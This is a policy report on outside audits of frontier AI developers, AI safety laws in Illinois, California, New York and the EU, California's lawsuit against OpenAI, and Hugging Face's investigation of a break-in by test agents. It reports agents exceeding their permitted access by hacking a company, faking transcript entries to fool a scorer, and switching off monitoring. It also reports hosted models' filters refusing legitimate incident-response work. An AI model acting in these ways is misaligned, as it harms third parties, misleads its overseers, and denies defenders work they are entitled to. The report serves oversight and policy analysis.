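None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. If METR concluded that Anthropic's next model was too dangerous to finish, Anthropic could let METR publish the report and continue training the model anyway. Anthropic could also truthfully tell customers and lawmakers that independent experts had full-time access to its systems. Voluntary evaluation might then do harm by reassuring people more than it protected them.

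The UK's AI Security Institute examined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch but could not properly test the final version. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. Anyone who heard only that a government institute had tested the model could easily have assumed that the institute was satisfied.

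The evaluators reply that they can publish bad news, and METR has done so. Anthropic's February risk report included a section on whether its models could automate AI research. In May METR (2026) reviewed that section and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model, and that the survey had a small sample and coarse questions. It said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research considerably at an earlier stage.

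Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any other evaluator, so at least one developer has not punished an evaluator for an unfavourable review. This is only one case, and Anthropic had by then publicly committed itself to embedded evaluation, so shutting out its best-known critic among the evaluators would have been embarrassing. But it does show that an evaluator can publish an unfavourable finding about a company whose permission it depends on.

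Evaluators also argue that accepting limited terms now leads to better ones later. Apollo calls its pilot a first step towards broader access and disclosure. Some evidence supports this argument. METR and Redwood said after their pilot that they expected more openness next time, and in November Apollo won the right to explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI also promised Apollo that it would not withhold data or demand cuts merely because a finding was unfavourable. A person familiar with Anthropic's negotiations told Reuters that the company became more flexible as they went on.

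This is a good case for accepting limited access, but such access does not give evaluators any power. A published finding changes a developer's behaviour only if customers, insurers, investors or a government act on it. Developers could give evaluators more influence by contract without giving them a veto. For example, a company could promise not to release a model until two weeks after the evaluator had published its findings, and to have its board answer any serious objection in writing. The company could still release the model against the evaluator's advice, but the public would be able to see that it had done so. Only a law could make every developer accept such terms.

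The risk of false reassurance is easier to reduce. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to include its scope and assurance level. If METR states at the top of its first report on OpenAI that the report covers a single training run at AAL-1, OpenAI will find it much harder to present the report as approval of the whole company.

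## Laws, bills and accords on outside checks

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access voluntarily, and either company could stop. Illinois will be the first American state to require outside checks. Under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, the largest AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The other American laws still let developers report on themselves. European officials can inspect a model but don't have to.

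### The instruments compared

The Illinois law, SB 315, borrows much of its text from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three cover roughly the same companies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and they reserve the heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

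| Instrument | Status, November 2026 | Who must accept an outside check | Who checks | Access | Who sees the result | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies, by promise only | Outside auditor | No legal right | No legal duty to publish | No legal penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Auditor the developer hires | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Public and state, with redactions | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
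| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody | Developer reports on itself | None | Public sees the developer's reports; state gets incident reports | Fine of up to $1 million |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria for auditors due by January 2028 | Nobody, though developers may volunteer | Organisations the state designates | By contract | By contract | State can drop a bad auditor; courts can consider the audit |
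| California AB 1405 | Law; register due by January 2029 | AI auditors, who must register | State agency | Registration details | Public register | Unregistered auditors cannot sell covered audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Nobody | Developer reports on itself | None | Public sees the developer's reports; state gets incident reports | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
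| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk, if the AI Office decides to look | EU AI Office or experts it appoints | Documents and the model, including source code | AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal from the market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary since July 2025 | Companies that sign, with exceptions | Independent evaluators | Enough for their tests | AI Office | The developer must show in another way that it complies with the Act |

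The White House Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, Forbes reported in *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs*. President Trump called it "morally binding", but signatories can ignore it without breaking the law. Two bills pending in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would become binding only if passed.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU Act with the American laws that rely on self-reporting. That is right about developers' routine duties, but Article 92 of the Act also lets the AI Office do its own evaluation of a model when the developer's documents aren't enough, and Article 93 lets it restrict a model or take it off the European market. No American law in the table gives an official that power. The weakness of the EU system is that the Office doesn't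 have to do these evaluations, so a developer could go for years without one.

Illinois requires an audit but does not vet the auditors, while California will vet auditors but does not require an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney describes California's SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", covering their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813, CIO Dive reports. AB 1405 creates a register on which people can report an auditor's misconduct, and from 2029 it bans unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters.

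### An Illinois audit from start to finish

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which promised a month of safety tests before every release, has revenue of $2 billion and has trained a model above the threshold. In 2029, it skips the tests to beat a rival to market.

The promise is part of the developer's *frontier AI framework*, the safety rules that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires it to write, publish and follow. The developer picks its own auditor, which must have access to people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The Act does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers an auditor's shares in the developer, but a court might have to decide whether it also covers the money a consulting firm earns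 by installing the developer's models for clients.

The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. The Act does not mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor that wanted either would have to argue that "materials" includes them or get the developer to agree. The audit's scope resembles AAL-2 because it covers internal controls across the whole company, but an auditor that only read the documents it received would be closer to AAL-1.

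If the auditor finds that the test records do not exist, its report must describe the deviation, explain it and recommend improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send the same copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The developer may first cut trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years.

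Even if the attorney general asks for the report, the Act entitles him only to the redacted version. The state would probably have to open an investigation or go to court to see the rest. The restriction is strange because the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, so the legislature could have given officials the whole report without making it public.

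The developer violates the Act if it breaks its own framework, so the attorney general can now sue it, though nobody else can sue under the Act. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the developer gained $100 million by skipping the tests, so the fine alone would not deter it even if discovery were certain. If discovered, the developer would also lose $400 million in customers, damages and other fines. Adding the $1 million fine to that loss lowers the chance of discovery needed to make the promise credible from 25% to 24.9%.

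The audit could matter much more than the fine. An auditor who reliably noticed missing test records would raise the chance of discovery well above 25%, unless the finding was redacted.

The developer could also legally delete the month of tests from its framework, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days of the change. The Act sets no minimum standard for the tests, so the auditor would be checking the company's conduct against its own, weaker rules. Anthropic would not have faced a penalty under this law for rewriting its pause promise in February 2026, because it published both the new policy and its reasons.

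Illinois lets developers weaken their safety rules but makes it harder to do so quietly. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and what it did to follow its framework. A false statement about any of this is a separate violation unless the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

### Why the July breach escaped the reporting rules

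When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. All three states define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). It covers four kinds of event:

- somebody steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, and death or injury results
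- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to bring such deception out

The July attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so deception was the only remaining ground for requiring a report. Arnold and Llerena, writing soon after the attack, thought OpenAI might not have had to report it. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to finish their task. The test measured hacking, so it was probably not "designed to elicit" deception. The hardest condition to meet was the higher risk of catastrophe, because an attack that did limited damage falls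 far short of one that kills dozens of people.

The evidence of deception grew stronger in August, when the METR and Redwood investigators found that agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as monitoring by the developer. One could also argue that hundreds of agents jointly hacking a company shows a higher risk of catastrophe. So Arnold and Llerena's "arguably" still seems right. OpenAI may have had a duty to report, but a company that wanted to stay silent would have had a respectable legal defence.

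The state laws would not have informed the public much even if they had clearly applied. In Illinois a report need only contain the date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It goes to two state offices and is exempt from freedom of information requests. The public gets anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2029. The Illinois Act also doesn't require a developer whose model has hacked a company to tell that company. OpenAI's voluntary statement of 21 July gave the public far more information than an Illinois report would have.

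The state AI laws did not require Hugging Face to report the attack, because they place that duty on the model's developer rather than the victim of an attack. Data protection laws can require a hacked company to notify regulators or the people affected if the intruder took personal data, so any duty Hugging Face had under them would depend on what was in the private data the agents took. No AI law required it to publish an account of the attack, including the detailed timeline that helped outsiders understand it.

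New York's and Illinois's rules will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but they use the same definition, so a repeat of the July attack could go unreported under them too. The EU's rules are more likely to require a report. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. This duty already existed in July, but the AI Office could not yet impose fines. The Act covers models on the European market, but most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model. A report would most clearly have been due for the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. That report would have gone to the AI Office, not to the public.

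Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on what governments could learn about the risks from an event. Unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability and security failures would then qualify before anyone got hurt. They would keep most of these reports brief, allow more time for them, and give officials the power to investigate when a brief report isn't enough. They also warn against tying reports to risk assessments that companies can choose not to make. Illinois does this by requiring developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from using their models internally, so a developer that assesses less has less to report.

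A wider reporting duty would produce more false alarms, and a state office could struggle to read hundreds of reports. But a brief report takes little work, and an office that sees every developer's reports could spot a fault that several developers share, such as the open connection in Irregular's test environment.

### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without enough safeguards and monitoring, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit makes two claims under laws much older than SB 53. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations'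 systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. They may range from an agent that used a forbidden website to the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without the list, outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

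OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. The first point is partly fair, since models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into real systems in 2026. But the attack on Hugging Face was by far the largest of these cases, and OpenAI's staff had restarted the tests days after finding a serious compromise. Similar accidents at other companies don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

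Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as a violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. Under that approach, if a million users received one, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

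The court order could matter most. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test machines properly and appoint an outside monitor to check compliance, with powers that METR and Apollo lack. A lawsuit also lets the state demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which could reveal why nobody stopped the June run. Other developers would probably pay attention to a judgment against OpenAI, even though it wouldn't bind them.

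Suing after the harm has limits. No court has ruled on the claims, and a case like this can take years, while developers release new models every few months. Any money awarded would go mainly to the state, so Hugging Face would probably have to sue separately to recover its costs. The outcome of the nuisance claim is also hard to predict, because California has to argue that the tests endangered the wider public, although most of the damage in July fell on one company. A judge would have to weigh a technical risk that experts still dispute.

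A more worrying limit is that a developer that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results gives prosecutors more to work with than one that does neither. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. (That sounds closer to the deception covered by SB 53 than the Hugging Face attack does.) The state could reduce this problem by imposing smaller penalties on developers that disclose voluntarily. It could also make reporting compulsory, so that silence was itself a violation.

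### Objections to state control

Government oversight is often criticized as too slow, and the dates in these laws support that criticism. Illinois will start its audits about 18 months after Pritzker signed the law, and California's register of auditors is due more than two years after Newsom signed AB 1405. By then, developers will have replaced every model on sale today, perhaps several times. Governments can move faster than this, as the government order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed in June 2026. Legislatures can also put the basic duty in a statute and let an agency update the details, which is why Arnold and Llerena repeatedly discuss rulemaking powers.

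Expertise is a harder problem. After the July attack, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model that month, but OpenAI had only been testing it internally. An office that makes this mistake would struggle to supervise tests or releases. The UK's AI Security Institute is evidence that a government can hire people who understand frontier models, though its runaway tests in July suggest that expertise doesn't prevent accidents. Few American states could afford an equivalent. Arnold and Llerena think the federal government will have to lead on matters of national security.

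Politics could also affect enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and he is an elected politician who could go after a company his voters dislike or overlook a violation by one they like. Money can also encourage leniency. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Depending so heavily on two companies gives California a reason to go easy on them, but it sued one of them anyway, which is some evidence that a state can resist that temptation.

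Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit both kinds of favouritism, but they would not remove the largest political risk, which is that a government able to switch off a model for safety reasons could do so for other reasons. That risk is a good reason to keep the power to stop a model narrow and open to challenge in court, but a much weaker reason to bar officials from reading audit reports.

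### Objections to private auditors

A private auditor avoids most of these problems but depends on the company that hires it. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year without giving a reason. Like any evaluator that hopes to be rehired, the auditor has an incentive to be lenient. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified firms at first, since traditional auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. A shortage would limit developers' ability to shop around, but it would also leave them relying on a few firms that all need their business.

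Lenient auditing can become more dangerous when an auditor's approval has legal force, as the history of SB 813 shows. A March 2025 draft would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The certifying bodies would have been selling legal protection, and the most lenient would have had the most to offer. A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. The final law drops that presumption and lets courts treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

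The legislature was right to remove the immunity, but this also removed developers' main reason to volunteer for an audit. A developer that doesn't expect to be sued has little to gain from an audit under SB 813, and a developer with something to hide risks a lot. The simplest fix would be to combine the two states' laws. A state would require the audit, as Illinois does, and would assign each developer an auditor from a list it had vetted, as California plans to. The developer would still pay for the audit but couldn't choose a more lenient auditor.

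AB 1405 would help a little, because an auditor could lose its place on the register for misconduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, industry associations, including TechCA, opposed an earlier version with rules on auditors' conflicts of interest. This suggests that they expected the rules to have some effect, since companies rarely fight rules they think will have none, but it doesn't prove that the rules would work.

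### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI standards body, funded by the industry and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. It writes rules for its members, sends its own examiners to inspect them, and can fine or expel them from the business. Its members' fees fund it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

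The FINRA model addresses several of the objections above. A broker can't choose its FINRA examiner or refuse to renew the examiner's contract. An industry-funded body can pay higher salaries than a state government can, and change technical rules without waiting for a legislature. It would also be somewhat less exposed to political pressure than an elected attorney general. David Victor makes similar claims about the nuclear industry's system of inspections by fellow engineers.

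FINRA's power rests on law, however. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join it, so expulsion can end a broker's business. An AI body without such a law could expel a developer but not stop it from operating, and the most careless developers would be the least likely to join. Large customers or insurers could make membership worthwhile by refusing to deal with non-members, but they can't be relied on to do so while the most capable models are in such demand.

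Capture is also a greater danger in AI than in stockbroking. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, though the largest pay far more than the rest. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget, and a threat to leave would be hard to ignore. They would also employ most of the people qualified to write its rules. They might agree on tests they could all pass, or on paperwork that a smaller rival or the publisher of an open-weight model couldn't afford. Compulsory membership would remove the threat to leave, and a board with a majority from outside the industry would help prevent the developers from writing rules in their own favor.

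In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reported that its examiners had missed warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, who was running a fraud worth billions of dollars. They missed them even though they had independent funding and legal powers, and had received some of the warnings directly. Inspectors at an AI body would face the same problem, and their job would be harder because they would be looking for misbehaviour that the developer itself may not have noticed.

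## Hugging Face investigates with a model it runs itself

A company under attack needs answers within hours and can't wait for an auditor's report, which can take months. In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with hosted models, before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The model developers' safeguards blocked much of the work, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own servers.

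### Refused by the safeguards

The intruders had left a record of more than 17,000 actions, far too many for people to read quickly. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to put the actions in order, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This meant sending a model large amounts of genuine attack commands and malicious code. The filters blocked this material because it was much the same as what an attacker who wanted help would send.

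Hugging Face did not say at first whose models these were. Its longer account of 27 July named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5's blocked requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. That model had its own hacking filters.

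When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 on 30 June, it said it had deliberately set its filters to catch some requests that it knew were likely to be harmless, according to The Stack. This is a defensible choice if one missed attack could do more damage than thousands of needless refusals. But most of the refusals fall on defenders, because they far outnumber attackers. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from attackers and the rest from defenders, and that a filter blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the defenders'. It would block 95 requests from attackers and 4,995 from defenders. An investigator submitting real attack records would be blocked more often than the average defender, because the records look just like an attack.

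Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company ran a compressed version published by the chipmaker Nvidia, and used it to decode the intruders' disguised messages and build a tool for browsing the records. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding the messages. Hugging Face says that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

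The company said that running the model itself meant nobody else's filters could lock it out, and that no attacker data, including the credentials in it, left its own systems. Some of those credentials may still have worked, so sending them to an AI developer could have given another company access to the accounts they belonged to. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", and added that this advice was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

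Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter, telling Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that a company in the middle of an incident cannot work with tools that refuse to examine malicious code, or have its account flagged for trying. Delangue has a business interest in saying this because his company depends on open models. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who has no such obvious interest, described the same problem in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. He still uses the older Opus 4.6 for security work because the newer models' safeguards increasingly block legitimate analysis.

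David Sacks, the former White House adviser, concluded from the episode that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. His argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones at hacking. It would hold if the two were equally good, but if the hosted models are better, their filters still keep attackers from using capabilities they cannot download elsewhere.

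### Would vetted access have come in time?

Developers' main reply is that genuine defenders can apply for looser restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that checks who applicants are, after which the models refuse fewer of their requests for work such as analysing malicious software. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a similar programme, in place in July, that aimed to decide on applications within two business days.

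The agents were active from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July and were busiest on Saturday. If Hugging Face had applied to Anthropic that Saturday, a decision within the target time could have arrived as late as Tuesday, the day after Hugging Face cut the intruders off. If it had applied on Monday, the decision could have taken until Wednesday. By then the company would have lost two days when it most needed to know which credentials to replace.

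A decision could have come sooner. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But people responding to an emergency can't count on getting approval that quickly.

A better defence of the programmes is that Hugging Face could have joined one in the spring. Hugging Face itself advises preparing before an incident, and filling in a form takes much less work than setting up a server. Early approval would probably have reduced the refusals. It would not have removed them all, because Anthropic's programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable, and it still blocked some requests from approved users, including those about mass data theft. OpenAI's programme still blocked credential theft and techniques for staying hidden. Both companies meant to stop people from doing these things, but records of someone else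 doing them might also trigger a filter.

If Hugging Face had been approved early, it would also have lost the second benefit. Anthropic required approved customers to let it keep their data, and OpenAI did not exempt them from data retention by default. An investigator could remove the passwords from the logs before sharing them, but that is slow and error-prone when the attacker has disguised the passwords.

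OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme and announced this on 21 July, in the same statement in which it took responsibility for the attack. By OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face had already begun its reconstruction with open models when the two companies' teams first made contact.

Both developers have since expanded their programmes. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak Blue, now list incident response as a permitted use.

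| Programme | Relevant work it covers | Target for a decision | Does the developer keep the data? | Main limit for an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Defensive work that could also help attackers | Two business days | Yes | Excludes Fable |
| Anthropic's Defense Access, December 2026 | Incident response, malware analysis | Two days | Yes, with some exemptions | Some refusals remain |
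| OpenAI, June 2026 | Malware analysis, sorting of vulnerabilities | None stated | Yes, by default | Approval is not automatic |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, November 2026 | Incident response, malware analysis | None stated | Yes, by default | Newest models keep their standard safeguards |

Anthropic's target was seven business days in October and back to two by December. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a customer's access if it sees activity that it thinks breaks its policies. A customer with vetted access has less to fear from the filters but still relies on the developer's staffing and judgement.

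The tiers with looser safeguards may also be less permissive than they sound. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards answered 1.5% of a set of security requests. The Daybreak Blue version answered about 2%, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered 57.3%. If most of the requests were for help with attacks, Blue was not supposed to answer them. Still, an investigator whose evidence resembles an attack might notice little difference between Blue and the ordinary version.

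The non-profit OpenMined argues in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* that the developer refused because it could not check who was asking or where the logs came from. If Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own machines and that its security team was reading them, the developer could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined is developing technology to provide such proof, so it has a stake in the idea. The proposal is attractive because it would leave the filter in place for everybody else. But both companies would have to install the system before an attack, and the developer would still receive the logs unless it also offered a private way to process them.

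### What running a model requires

An operator that runs its own model takes on the work a developer normally does for its customers. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared for this because it had many AI engineers and suitable hardware. Most companies would have to build this capacity from nothing.

An operator would first need the weights and a licence to use them. NVIDIA (2026) publishes its version of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and imposes almost no conditions. Other open-weight licences can be stricter, so someone has to read them. The operator should also confirm that its downloaded files match those the developer published. This was a concern in July because many operators get their weights from Hugging Face, although Hugging Face had found no tampering.

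The operator also needs hardware that can hold the entire model in fast memory. A model's size is usually given in *parameters*, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The memory it needs also depends on how many bits the operator uses to store each parameter. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up 1,050 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits it takes up half that. A server with eight processors that have 141 GB of memory each provides 1,128 GB.

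| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Memory left in a 1,128 GB server |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 525 GB | 603 GB |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 78 GB |
| 16 | 2,100 GB | Does not fit |

At 8 bits the model barely fits in the server's memory. It also needs working memory for the text it is processing, which grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. If each *token*, a word or piece of a word, takes 100 kilobytes, a log of a million tokens would need 100 GB. The server could not process that log in one go at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it could process about five such logs at the same time, with some memory left for the software.

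GLM-5.2 is smaller, with 753 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter it would take about 377 GB, though the actual figure is somewhat larger because Nvidia left parts of the model at higher precision. The model uses only 40 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster, but it still needs memory for all of them because the next token may use different ones. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1,400 GB even at 4 bits. Anyone may download it, but a company with one of these servers couldn't fit it in memory.

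Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes it less exact, which could make the model's answers worse. Nvidia compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of GLM-5.2 on five tests and found little difference. The 4-bit version scored 0.8 points lower on scientific programming, 0.1 lower on graduate-level science questions, and slightly higher on the other three. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this result because it sells processors for running the 4-bit version, but the tests are public and others can repeat them.

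The operator then installs serving software, such as SGLang or vLLM, which loads the weights, divides them among the processors and handles requests. Nvidia's instructions for GLM-5.2 are only a few lines long, and one of the settings lets the server run code that comes with the model. The agents got into Hugging Face partly through a data loader that ran outside code, so a careful operator would read the model's code first and cut the server off from the internet.

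Before relying on the model, the operator has to test whether it can do the job. None of Nvidia's five tests involves investigating an attack; in the one closest to office work, the model deals with customers of a telephone company. A security team could take an incident it has already solved, remove the conclusions and see whether the model reaches them. If the model misses 10 of 50 stolen credentials, the team knows roughly how much it will need to check the model's answers.

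The operator is also responsible for safeguards and monitoring. It has to decide who can use the model, whether the model can act or only read, and who reviews the logs of its use. An investigator's model needs to refuse less often than a public chatbot, but it also needs protection from the evidence it reads, because attackers can leave text in a log that instructs an AI to ignore certain entries. A model that follows such instructions will do less damage if it can only read and report than if it can also delete files or change passwords.

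The operator has to decide on each update. It has to install security fixes for the serving software promptly. It can keep the old weights as long as it likes, but new ones may become unavailable. China is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to its most capable systems, according to OpenMined, and the United States is reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Neither measure could disable a copy that is already running, though an American restriction might make it illegal to use.

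Running the model in-house requires staff who can restart the server at any hour, and smaller companies may struggle to provide either the staff or the server. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's announcement asked whether firms without an expensive server were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this work. That might be enough for a company that can wait overnight for an answer. Several companies could also share a server and its staff, or pay a trusted local firm to run one for them, but their logs would then leave their own premises again.

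### The lag behind closed models

The *lag* of open-weight models is how long they take to match a level of ability after a closed model reaches it. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026. Forlini reports that Business Insider put it level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in late April, so by this measure the lag was about eight weeks.

Other comparisons make the eight-week gap look even shorter. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in a test run by Arena, where developers judge models' work without knowing which model produced it. But the test covered only code for the visible part of websites. A model can be excellent at that and still lose track of an intruder who moves through a network for four days. Developers can also tune their models for well-known tests. Eight weeks is therefore better read as a lower estimate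 for demanding security work.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested recent open-weight and frontier models on simulated break-ins that take many steps. OpenAI cites the results as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long attacks. Defenders and governments would learn much more from the lag between open-weight and frontier models on such a test than from the lag on web design.

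Public models are also not the right comparison for every purpose. OpenAI called the research model behind most of the July attack even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Hugging Face reconstructed the attack with a model that was presumably considerably weaker. The company could do this because understanding an attack is usually easier than inventing one, and because it already had the logs. An open-weight model that is some months behind may be adequate for forensic work but much less useful for finding the next unknown flaw before an attacker does.

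The strength of Sacks's argument also depends on the lag. If open-weight models match hosted ones at hacking after eight weeks, a filter on a new hosted model delays attackers by about eight weeks. Defenders can use that time to fix flaws, but only if the filter lets them use the model. If the lag is a year, the filter delays attackers much longer, and a strict filter is easier to justify. In either case, giving vetted defenders access is more useful before an open-weight model catches up than after.

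### The Bridgewater result

An operator that has a model's weights can also *fine-tune* the model, or continue its training on the operator's own examples. The hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, did this with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on judgements by Bridgewater's investors. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* reports that the fine-tuned model scored 84.7% on financial documents, against 78.2% for the best frontier model, and cost nearly 14 times less to run.

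The fine-tuned model made about 15 mistakes in every 100 answers and the frontier model about 22. The explanation is plausible, because the frontier model had never seen Bridgewater's internal judgements. But the two companies ran the comparison themselves and, as The Decoder points out, both have products to sell. The gap of 6.5 points could also easily be luck if the test had 100 questions, though it would be hard to dismiss if there were 1,000.

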